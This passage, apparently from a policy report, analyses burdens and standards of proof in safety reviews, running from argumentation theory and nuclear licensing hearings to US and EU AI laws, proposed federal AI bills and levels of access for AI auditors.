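Calegari and Sartor also describe a completed labelling, in which anyone who accepts a conclusion must accept the steps that lead to it. In their example, a doctor has to prove that she was not negligent, and the evidence on whether she followed the medical guidelines is balanced. Under the basic labelling, she is found negligent, and the question of the guidelines stays open. Under the completed labelling, she is also found to have ignored them. For the pump, the completed labelling would turn a failure to prove safety into a finding that the motor is faulty. A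 safety record should use the basic labelling, because another company that buys the same motor may rely on the record.

The method can also give the parties different burdens within one argument. A patient might have to prove that the doctor is liable, while the doctor has to prove that she was careful. The labelling settles whether she was careful first, so a doctor who fails to prove her care cannot use it to resist liability. Similarly, if a regulator had to prove that a pump should be withdrawn but the company had to prove that its motor works, evenly balanced evidence about the motor could be enough for withdrawal. The method does not settle which burdens the law should assign.

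### Whether a doubter owes reasons

An assessor who only doubts the claim has nothing to prove, and under the pragma-dialectical rules her doubt obliges the developer to defend it. In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) use that term for the assessor's duty to respond when the developer questions the criticism itself.

They distinguish doubts by how much guidance each gives the developer. "Why is the pump safe?" is a *pure challenge*, because it does not indicate what kind of answer would help. "Why is the pump safe? What if the sensor is loose?" is a *bound challenge*, because it includes a consideration the developer can address. The developer can respond to a doubt with one of three requests. The assessor's duties then depend on whether she has already accepted the statement she now doubts.

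| The developer's request | If she never accepted the statement, or accepted it only provisionally | If both parties were presuming it |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain your doubt" | She may decline, though the discussion goes better if she answers | She must answer |
| "Argue for the opposite" | Proper only if she has asserted the opposite | Proper only if she has asserted the opposite |
| "Justify raising this at all" | Improper | She must answer |

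The assessor never accepted that the 400 tests represent home use, so if she doubts it, she need not say why. But she did agree to the value of maxDose, so if she reopens it, she has to say what has changed, such as a new study of children.

There is a good case for a stricter duty in safety reviews, requiring challengers to explain their doubts. A developer who receives a bare "why?" about a 500-page safety case may spend a month on the wrong chapter. Fabrizio Macagno argues in a commentary on van Laar that anyone who refuses to accept a position has an implicit reason, which they can state and defend. Stating it also takes less work than proving the opposite. In *Motivated Doubts*, van Laar (2014) maintains that a critic can explain a doubt without taking on any burden of proof. For example, an assessor can mention loose sensors without having to show that they cause overdoses. A duty to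 explain would also expose a challenger who keeps asking "why?" only to delay the product.

Marcelo Dascal, in a commentary published with van Laar and Krabbe's paper, objects that no such duty can hold in a dispute where each side wants to win, because hints help the opponent. Assessors are not supposed to try to win, but companies often do, and a company that knows exactly what worries the assessor can write an answer that satisfies her without changing the pump. A strict duty would also exclude people who have noticed something but cannot yet explain it, such as a nurse who finds that the pump "behaves oddly at night". Sometimes the argument has a gap, and the critic has no reason to give beyond "I don't see how this follows".

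Van Laar and Krabbe's middle position suits safety reviews better than either extreme, provided that an unexplained doubt loses force only after the developer has given a supported answer. Until then, the developer has not met its burden of proof, even if nobody can say what is wrong. After that, an assessor who is still not convinced has to say why, because otherwise the regulator cannot judge how much more likely her doubt would be if the pump were unsafe than if it were safe. If she fears that her reason will help the developer prepare a polished reply, she can give it to the regulator first and question the developer afterwards.

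## Burdens of proof in regulatory review

Under American nuclear law, someone who objects to a reactor licence must state the objection precisely, back it with facts or an expert's opinion, and point to the part of the application she disputes. The company has to answer her only if she does all this, and it must then prove its case before a panel of judges. Other laws divide the burdens between objector and company differently, and lawmakers are now choosing between these arrangements for AI.

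### One objection to a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States, and its *Rules of General Applicability* cover contested hearings under the Atomic Energy Act. Section 2.325 places the burden of proof on "the applicant or the proponent of an order". A company applying for a licence therefore carries the burden, but NRC staff carry it when they order a company to change something.

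Under Section 2.309, the objector must file a *contention*, a specific issue of law or fact that she wants the judges to decide. She must explain its basis, show that it matters to a finding the NRC has to make, cite supporting facts or expert opinion, and identify the passages of the application she disputes. If she objects that the application omits something, she must name the omission and explain why the law requires it to be included.

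Suppose a company wants to run its reactor for another twenty years. Buried pipes carry the cooling water, and the company plans to dig up and inspect one section every ten years. NRC renewal rules require the company to demonstrate that it will manage ageing well enough to keep the pipes working. A local group thinks the plan is inadequate. The table follows this invented dispute and shows, at each step, who would lose on the issue if the argument stopped there.

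| Step | Move | Who would lose if it stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company applies, and NRC staff begin their own review | The group, because only the staff would examine the plan |
| 2 | The group writes, "The plant is old and its pipes are unsafe" | The group, because the contention is too vague to admit |
| 3 | Before the deadline, the group rewrites it: the plan leaves ten years between inspections, but the company's own report describes a pipe in the same soil that corroded through in six | Nobody yet, because the judges have to rule on admission |
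| 4 | The company answers that the failed pipe had an older coating | Nobody yet |
| 5 | The judges admit the contention without deciding who is right about the coating | The group, because it has given no evidence at the hearing |
| 6 | The group's engineer testifies that the new coating also fails in this soil | The company |
| 7 | The company reports that a sensor sent through the pipes found no thinning | The group |
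| 8 | The engineer shows that the sensor cannot pass the bends, where corrosion is worst | The company |
| 9 | The company's expert disputes this, and the judges find the evidence balanced | The company |

The burden of persuasion stays with the company throughout. The group has an evidential burden at step 5. NRC appeal judges described this burden in a 1983 ruling on the Waterford plant in Louisiana, under which an objector must first bring enough evidence to make a case for her contention, and the applicant must then rebut it as part of its overall burden. From step 6 onwards, only the tactical burden moves.

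The company won't necessarily lose its licence if it loses at step 9, because it can add inspections at the bends. If the group had stopped at step 2, the judges would not have heard about the bends, even though the pipes and the plan are the same in both versions. NRC staff might have found the problem anyway, since they review every application. But in the hearing, the company's burden of proof protects the public only on issues that somebody has prepared well enough to raise.

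The NRC set the entry requirement this high in 1989, after complaints that objectors could get a hearing with vague claims and then search the company's documents for support. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 1990. The requirement stops people from using hearings merely to delay a plant. But the group also has to find an engineer before it has seen most of the company's records, and a pure challenge such as "why is this safe?" has no effect.

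The NRC has now shortened the procedure. In the rule it proposed in March 2026, it aimed to finish most cases in 8 to 14 months (NRC 2026). Two law firms read the proposal differently. Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), expected that objectors would have to name the specific legal requirement at issue, and that applicants would have to answer on the substance straight away, with evidence and expert declarations. Pillsbury thought that the proposal left the requirements for an admissible contention materially unchanged and mainly changed the deadlines.

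The NRC's final rule on contested hearings creates three tracks, and the simplest cases should take about six months (Newsroom America 2026, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*). The evidence stage, which used to last nine months or more, should now take about 3.5 to 4.5 months (Gayed 2026, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*). The NRC published the rule on 3 November. It takes effect thirty days later and applies to hearing opportunities that open from then on.

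Applicants have to meet the same standards as before, but hearings will now start as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The group in the example would have to make its case about the bends without the staff's findings, which might have supported it. A poor record ought to hurt the company, which has to persuade the judges, but it will hurt the group first if the group cannot get past step 5.

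### After an accident in Britain

When prosecutors charge a British employer with failing to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

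Suppose a worker at the insulin pump factory loses a finger in a press that had no guard. The prosecution shows that the press was dangerous. The company replies that a guard would have cost far too much, and the two sides' experts disagree about the price. If the court finds the experts equally convincing, the company is guilty.

A rule like this is in tension with the presumption of innocence, and a convicted businessman challenged it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). The Court of Appeal upheld section 40, reasoning that employers choose to go into business, that they know which precautions they considered, and that prosecutors must still prove the risk first. It also gave weight to the lack of a prison sentence for the offence. Parliament made prison possible for most of these offences in 2008, so that part of the reasoning is now weaker.

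Section 40 applies only in a prosecution, so an employer can run a dangerous press for years without having to prove anything. But it gives employers a reason to record each precaution they rejected and why. A safety case arguing that each risk is as low as reasonably practicable contains this record, so a company that wrote one honestly would have most of its defence ready.

### When the authority must show danger

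American law assigns the burden of proof differently for drugs and dietary supplements. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, when the government alleges that a dietary supplement is adulterated, the government "shall bear the burden of proof on each element."

The case of ephedra, a herbal stimulant in slimming pills, shows the harm this can do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed restrictions in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes. It did not ban ephedra until 2004, and a manufacturer's lawsuit kept the matter in the courts until 2006. Customers went on taking the pills for most of that time.

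Imported drug ingredients fall between the two. In Walton's heparin example, a legislator wanted to move the burden of proof from the FDA to the importers. The law already required less proof from the FDA than this proposal implied, because the agency can refuse a shipment that merely "appears" to be adulterated, based on samples or other information. In 2012 Congress also allowed the FDA to write regulations requiring importers to submit information demonstrating that a drug complies with the law.

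Yet neither the FDA's low standard nor the legislator's proposal would necessarily have stopped the contaminated heparin. The routine tests of the time could not distinguish the contaminant, a chemically altered substance, from heparin. An importer who had to prove the shipment clean could have submitted results from those same tests. The regulator would have needed to ask for a better test, whoever had the burden of proof.

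### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle applies when the evidence of danger is incomplete. Governments adopted one version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version rules out only the argument that a regulator must wait for proof. A group of scientists and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, stating that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

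The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong principle of this kind forbids everything. No developer can prove that a pump will never harm anyone, so the regulator could never approve one. The principle would also forbid refusing the pump, because patients would go on making mistakes with syringes and nobody can prove that refusal is safe.

Sunstein's first point treats two separate choices as one. A lawmaker has to decide who bears the burden of proof and how strong that proof must be. Requiring certainty would amount to a ban no matter who had to supply the proof, but American reactor companies only have to show that their case is more likely true than not. Europe's REACH regulation, which rests partly on the precautionary principle, requires manufacturers to supply safety data before they sell a chemical, and they have registered more than 20,000 substances.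 Supplying data is easier than proving safety, and inspectors have found many of the files incomplete, but regulators can clearly require manufacturers to make the first move without closing the market.

The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden. Suppose a shipment of heparin has a 40% chance of being contaminated. An importer who had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it was clean would succeed, because it is 60% likely to be clean. An FDA inspector who needs only an appearance of contamination could refuse the same shipment. People who want more caution sometimes campaign to move the burden onto companies when they would gain more from changing the standard.

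The protection that a burden of proof provides also depends on the claim to be proved. A reactor company has to show that there is, more likely than not, "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, so the modest standard applies to a demanding claim. If the company had to show only that its reactor would probably not melt down this year, the burden and the standard could be the same, but the rule would provide almost no protection.

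Sunstein's second point still holds. A regulator who looks only at the harm from approving a product will refuse too often, whoever bears the burden of proof. The threshold in the previous section weighs the loss from a wrong approval against the benefit of a right one.

### Whether AI developers should have to show safety

Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues argued in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that companies developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. They took the idea from fields such as nuclear power. The evidence could come from how a model behaves, what researchers find inside it, and how the company trained it. It could also cover the company's security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

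The opposing argument is that such a rule would in practice be a ban. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can list, so a developer that had to rule out every catastrophe could never release one. In 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a related objection to a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. He called it an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would stop speech before it happened. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Duffield in *RTFB*, was unimpressed. American courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

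A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB*, who seemed to favour the bill, thought its supporters should admit that the point was to halt fast progress. The commenter compared the bill to the FDA, which they said has suppressed most new drugs, and to the NRC, which they blamed for decades in which the United States built almost no reactors. They noted that France had no NRC and built an impressive nuclear industry.

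The French example is weaker than it looks, because the operator in France also had to submit safety reports to the country's nuclear safety authorities. If French companies could build dozens of reactors while having to argue for their safety, the burden of proof alone did not stop the Americans. Cost, politics and the way the NRC applied its rules are possible explanations.

Wasil and colleagues also ask for less than literal proof. A developer has to present evidence that a risk is below a threshold. For a weak model this may be easy, because tests can show that it cannot do anything very dangerous, but it gets harder as models become more capable. If the threshold were as strict as the one in 10 million a year in Buhl and colleagues' example, probably no developer could support that figure for the most capable models, because nobody has the accident records needed to do so. The rule would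 then ban those models until methods improve.

The disagreement is about whether a ban would be a mistake when a developer cannot show that the chance of a disaster is tolerable. Somebody who thinks the disaster could kill millions will want the model delayed. Somebody who thinks rival countries will build the same model anyway will see little safety gained by waiting and a large benefit lost. Neither view depends on who carries the burden of proof. But a rule that puts the burden on the developer makes waiting the default until the two sides agree on the facts, which is why they fight over the rule.

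### What the AI laws require

No American state requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If California's Attorney General accuses a company of breaking the law, the state has to prove it in court.

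A developer therefore has to explain itself without having to persuade anyone. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without such a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but the developer still chooses how much to promise.

New York came closer to a rule about safety itself. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the state would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced this prohibition with duties similar to California's. It applies from January 2027.

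The European Union puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Signatories to its Code of Practice must report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market, and must include their reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable. The report resembles a short safety case, except that the developer accepts its own argument without waiting for anyone's approval. Signing is voluntary (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), but it is a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

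The burden shifts to the European Commission when it wants to intervene. To fine a company, which it has had the power to do since August 2026, it must establish that the company broke the Act. It can tell a company to reduce a risk once its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is a lower standard than proof of danger but a higher one than suspicion.

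### Who has to persuade whom to stop a model

The most developed American proposal is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed the idea in June as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and in September the legislative tracker LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

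The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation that the government licenses. The verifier would judge whether the developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A bad report would not block a release. The developer would have fourteen days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether the planned response is adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

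The Secretary could then suspend the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and at that hearing the Secretary would have to demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

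The bill leaves "adequate evidence" undefined. In federal procurement rules, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than the balance of probabilities. So the burden is on the government, as the official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office emphasises, but it is light. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding, on the facts at that time, that the danger is still there.

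A developer might fairly complain that the Secretary both issues the order and decides whether the evidence for it is adequate. The bill allows a hearing officer, but the Secretary would choose the officer. A federal court could set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is hard for a company to show.

The verifiers would face a version of section 40. If a model they had approved was inadequately safeguarded, they would lose their licence unless they could demonstrate that they had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to make it was to blame. This gives verifiers a strong reason to write objections down. The bill makes it much harder for an injured person to sue a careless verifier successfully than for the government to punish one, because the injured person would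 have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, the third of the four standards in the previous section.

The Senate is working on its own bill. Its negotiators want to impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. A right to challenge a decision in court would not by itself settle who has to prove what.

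Anthropic proposed a much heavier burden for the government. Politico published the company's draft bill on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports a threshold similar to the FRONTIER Act's, an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington instead of issuing the order itself, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

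According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to explain in detail why the model is dangerous, separately from anything an outside evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would not also be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

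In terms of the earlier formula, the judge would be told to count the benefit lost through a wrong refusal but not the loss from a wrong approval. That loss would still matter to a limited extent, because Commerce has to show a risk of at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before the judge weighs anything. But the instruction wouldn't require the judge to give a risk to a million people more weight than a risk to 51, although the formula would call for a much lower standard of proof for the larger risk.

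The evaluators are the other weak point, because they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

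Anthropic's draft has one advantage over the FRONTIER Act, in that the party asking for the order does not decide whether to grant it. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch, and such a company has reason to want an independent judge. But lawmakers could provide the same protection with a lighter burden by letting Commerce suspend a model at once on adequate evidence and requiring a judge, instead of an officer chosen by the Secretary, to review the order within days.

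| Law or proposal | State in early December 2026 | What the developer has to show | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Its framework, its model reports and its incidents | That the developer broke these duties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, applies from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | That the developer broke these duties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August | Its reasons for judging the risks acceptable | A breach, for a fine, or a serious and substantiated concern, to require a reduction in risk |
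| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, not passed | Its framework and its answers to a licensed verifier | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiations | No text published by mid-September | Probably that it took care to prevent catastrophe | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | The results of an outside evaluation | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a judge who owes it no deference |
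| Affirmative safety | Academic proposal | That risks are below the regulator's thresholds | Nothing, if the developer fails |

Suppose an outside evaluator estimates a 10% chance that a new model will help someone kill several hundred people within the next few months. Under affirmative safety, the developer could not release it at any threshold a regulator would be likely to set. California law would allow the release once the developer had published its reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably suspend it, because a 10% chance is a foreseeable and material risk. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge that the harm was imminent, and the judge might well doubt that a 10% chance is enough.

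Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic will revise the draft. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he did not commit the company to a lighter burden for the government.

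## Unequal information and power between proponent and challenger

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is balanced, but in most safety reviews the developer decides which evidence the assessor sees. Dialogue models mostly leave out this imbalance. Hamblin's two players, White and Black, can make the same moves, and the pragma-dialectical freedom rule protects both parties equally. The table lists four ways in which the parties to real reviews are unequal, with an invented example of each for the insulin pump.

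| What the models assume | What often happens in a review | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties can examine the matter in dispute | The developer has the system, the test rig and the records | The assessor reads a summary of the 400 tests but not the sensor logs |
| Each party puts forward whatever bears on the question | The developer chooses what to disclose | The safety case leaves out the motor that ran on after the stop signal |
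| Both parties have time to reply | The developer sets the timetable | The assessor gets 500 pages three weeks before the launch |
| Neither party depends on the other | The developer picks and pays the reviewer | The assessor's firm hopes to review the next pump too |

Outside evaluators of frontier AI are often in a weaker position than this assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Developers who gave more access usually did so under a confidential contract, and they could influence when the evaluators tested, what they tested and what they published.

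### Arguing with private knowledge

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, study a game in which the proponent tries to prove a claim and the opponent tries to prove its opposite. The players share a set of facts, and each also has rules of inference that the other cannot see. Once a player uses a rule, it becomes public and either side may build on it. Every move has to reverse the current result, and a player who can't do this passes and loses.

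They illustrate the problem with a murder suspect, an example from earlier work. The prosecutor says that the suspect's ID card lay near the scene, and the suspect replies that somebody had stolen it. Later he offers the alibi that he was at facility A at the time. Nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi contradicts his story about the theft. The prosecutor could make that argument only after the suspect volunteered where he had been.

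One of their formal examples, adapted here to the pump, shows how a careful player avoids this. Suppose both parties know that patients wear the pump in bed and that it has an alarm. The developer has two private arguments that the pump is safe with a loose sensor. One is that the alarm stops the pump when the sensor comes loose. The other is that the software averages readings over ten minutes, which smooths out false ones. The assessor knows that software of this kind reacts slowly, and that a slow pump is dangerous for a sleeping patient.

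If the developer mentions only the alarm, the assessor has no reply, because she doesn't know that the software averages anything. If the developer also mentions the averaging, the assessor can use it to defeat the claim, even though the pump is the same.

Saying as little as possible doesn't always work either. Suppose the assessor's objection is that sleeping patients miss alarms, and the developer knows that the pump also vibrates. If the developer mentions only the alarm, the assessor wins by raising the objection on her next move. Mentioning the vibration at the start would have blocked it.

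Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing which private rules to play in a turn is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. A computer can quickly check whether one selection of rules wins the turn, but a player with 30 private rules has more than a billion selections to choose from.

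This gives a challenger little protection, because the theorem concerns the hardest cases and a developer with six arguments has only 64 selections to consider. The assessor faces the same difficulty in choosing her own replies. Her main disadvantage is that her best objection may depend on a premise that only the developer has. When she can't think of an objection, she learns something about what the developer released but little about the pump. Even Prakken and colleagues' theorem about completed dialogues covers only arguments that the players could build from the record.

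The challenger should therefore spend much of her effort asking for material. A single question, "How does the software process the readings?", would have revealed the averaging, but the players in Governatori and colleagues' game can't ask questions. Their game is also harder on the opponent than a safety review should be, because the opponent has to prove the opposite claim, while an assessor needs only to doubt.

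Players can also cheat by colluding or by spying on each other's private arguments. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, exploiting either kind of cheating generally takes more computation than playing honestly if players may make only minimal moves. That might deter software agents, but a human reviewer who wants next year's contract can collude just by not asking a question.

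### Leveson's criticism

Developers also select evidence without meaning to. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases for this reason. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. Her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, object that people whose goal is to prove a system safe will focus on the evidence that it is, and that there is always some way to argue for safety, whether or not the system is safe.

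Her example of a better method is a study of a new American missile defence system by analysts who were not advocates for it. They looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios every component worked as intended and the cause was a missing case in the software or an obscure quirk of timing, so an argument based on reliable components would have missed them.

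Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. Matthew Squair (2014) took a milder view in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. He said he would have more faith in safety cases if they had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if their authors had to argue that the system was *unsafe*.

In the same thread, Leveson claimed that a prescribed process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator. She is right about the choice of tests. If a rule had required a quarter of the pump's tests to use a loose sensor, the developer could not have relied on 400 tests with a perfect one. But somebody still has to decide which hazards to list and how hard to look for them. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, had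 already warned that beautiful paperwork about a review often has no bearing on whether the review was any good.

### Replies from safety case advocates

Most advocates accept the charge of bias. Habli and colleagues call it credible, although they reject the complaint that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

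A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* disagreed. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and he saw no sign of systematic bias. But if a company's engineers are biased, both regulators would receive the same biased document.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire, gave a stronger answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). He agreed that bias is a problem and said that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. He also disputed Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. She gave no source, and he thought published data from the North Sea did not support it.

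Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped to build, and his answer depends on having a capable regulator. He mentions that British and Australian regulators seem to have had higher status and better pay than American ones. Leveson doubts that the United States would find, or pay for, enough people who can evaluate such arguments. The two may therefore agree that a safety case without a strong challenger is a poor basis for a licence, and differ mainly over how often there will be a strong challenger.

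Hawkins and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, try to reduce the bias earlier, while the developer is still writing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that outside reviewers usually come in only now and then, mostly near the end. They want developers to ask of each piece of evidence *e* whether it distinguishes the claim *c* from its negation. One measure they recommend is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)].

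The 400 clean tests all used a firmly attached sensor, so they were about as likely to come out clean whether or not the pump is safe with a loose sensor. For the claim that it is safe, the measure is therefore close to 0. If the developer then ran 50 tests with half-attached sensors and all came out clean, a result with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, the measure would be 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough labels such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but even a rough label would have exposed the problem with the 400 tests.

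They also recommend building a *counter-case*, by which they mean a full argument that the top-level claim is false. An outsider without the records can rarely build one, but to challenge the safety case she only needs to show that it doesn't justify its claim.

These methods help when developers are fooling themselves, but not when a developer has noticed the problem and decided not to mention it.

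### Making silence costly

The simplest remedy is to put the evidential burden on the party with access to the evidence. An assessor who suspects a problem with loose sensors should have to name it, and the developer should then have to produce the evidence. This works well for hazards that somebody has thought of. But the developer can still meet the burden with selective evidence, as with the 50 tests in which engineers always unplugged the sensor completely. A regulator can prevent some of this by asking the developer to list every test before it starts and report a result for each one afterwards, including any it abandoned.

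Courts have another remedy, *adverse inference*. If a party withholds evidence it could produce, the court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality when setting the damages.

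Missing evidence already counts against a developer with the burden of proof. Adverse inference, the presumption that withheld evidence is unfavorable, also reduces confidence in the evidence the developer did provide. It would matter most under laws like California's SB 53 or the proposed FRONTIER Act, where the government has to prove its case with records that the company keeps.

How much the assessor can infer from a refusal depends on what reasons an honest company might have to refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pump's motor logs reveal a serious fault, and that a company with bad logs would always withhold them. If half of all companies with harmless logs would also refuse, to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a fault only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If the regulator offers a secure room where one inspector can read the logs, perhaps only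 2% of companies with harmless logs would still refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance of a fault to about 85%.

Inferring the worst from a developer's silence also requires the assessor to know that the evidence exists. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about silence, sellers who can prove their quality will disclose it, except the very worst. This fails if a seller can plausibly say that it never checked, so a developer may prefer not to run a test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. The paper calls for AI developers to document how they engaged with risks, and mentions a 1932 American ruling that could help. The court found a tugboat's owners negligent for not having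 a working radio receiver, even though this was normal at the time, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a company that skips a cheap test should not escape blame just because its competitors skip it too.

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts presume fault when a company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, but abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The EU's revised product liability law contains a similar presumption and covers software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only helps people who have already suffered harm.

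### Levels of access for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get deep, secure access to companies' private information and state how much assurance each audit gives. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system, some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
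| AAL-2, moderate | Months with the main systems, samples of logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results, and practice that departs from policy | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to everything, including the models' internal workings | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
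| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon.

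So auditors could start immediately only at a level where they take the company's word for most things. An AAL-1 audit can't answer a critic who suspects that the developer is hiding something, and shouldn't be presented as if it could. AAL-2 is an improvement because the auditor can ask for material instead of only testing what the company provides. An auditor with samples of the pump's test logs could have noticed the perfect sensor.

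Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditing only the best-behaved product. A company may have an internal model with broader permissions and weaker safeguards than the one it sells, and a favourable report on the public model gives no information about the internal one.

The company also gets some protection, because it can correct factual errors before publication and may fix problems that the auditors find. Fixing them is good for safety, but readers of the published report may then underestimate how many problems there were.

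### Who pays the reviewer

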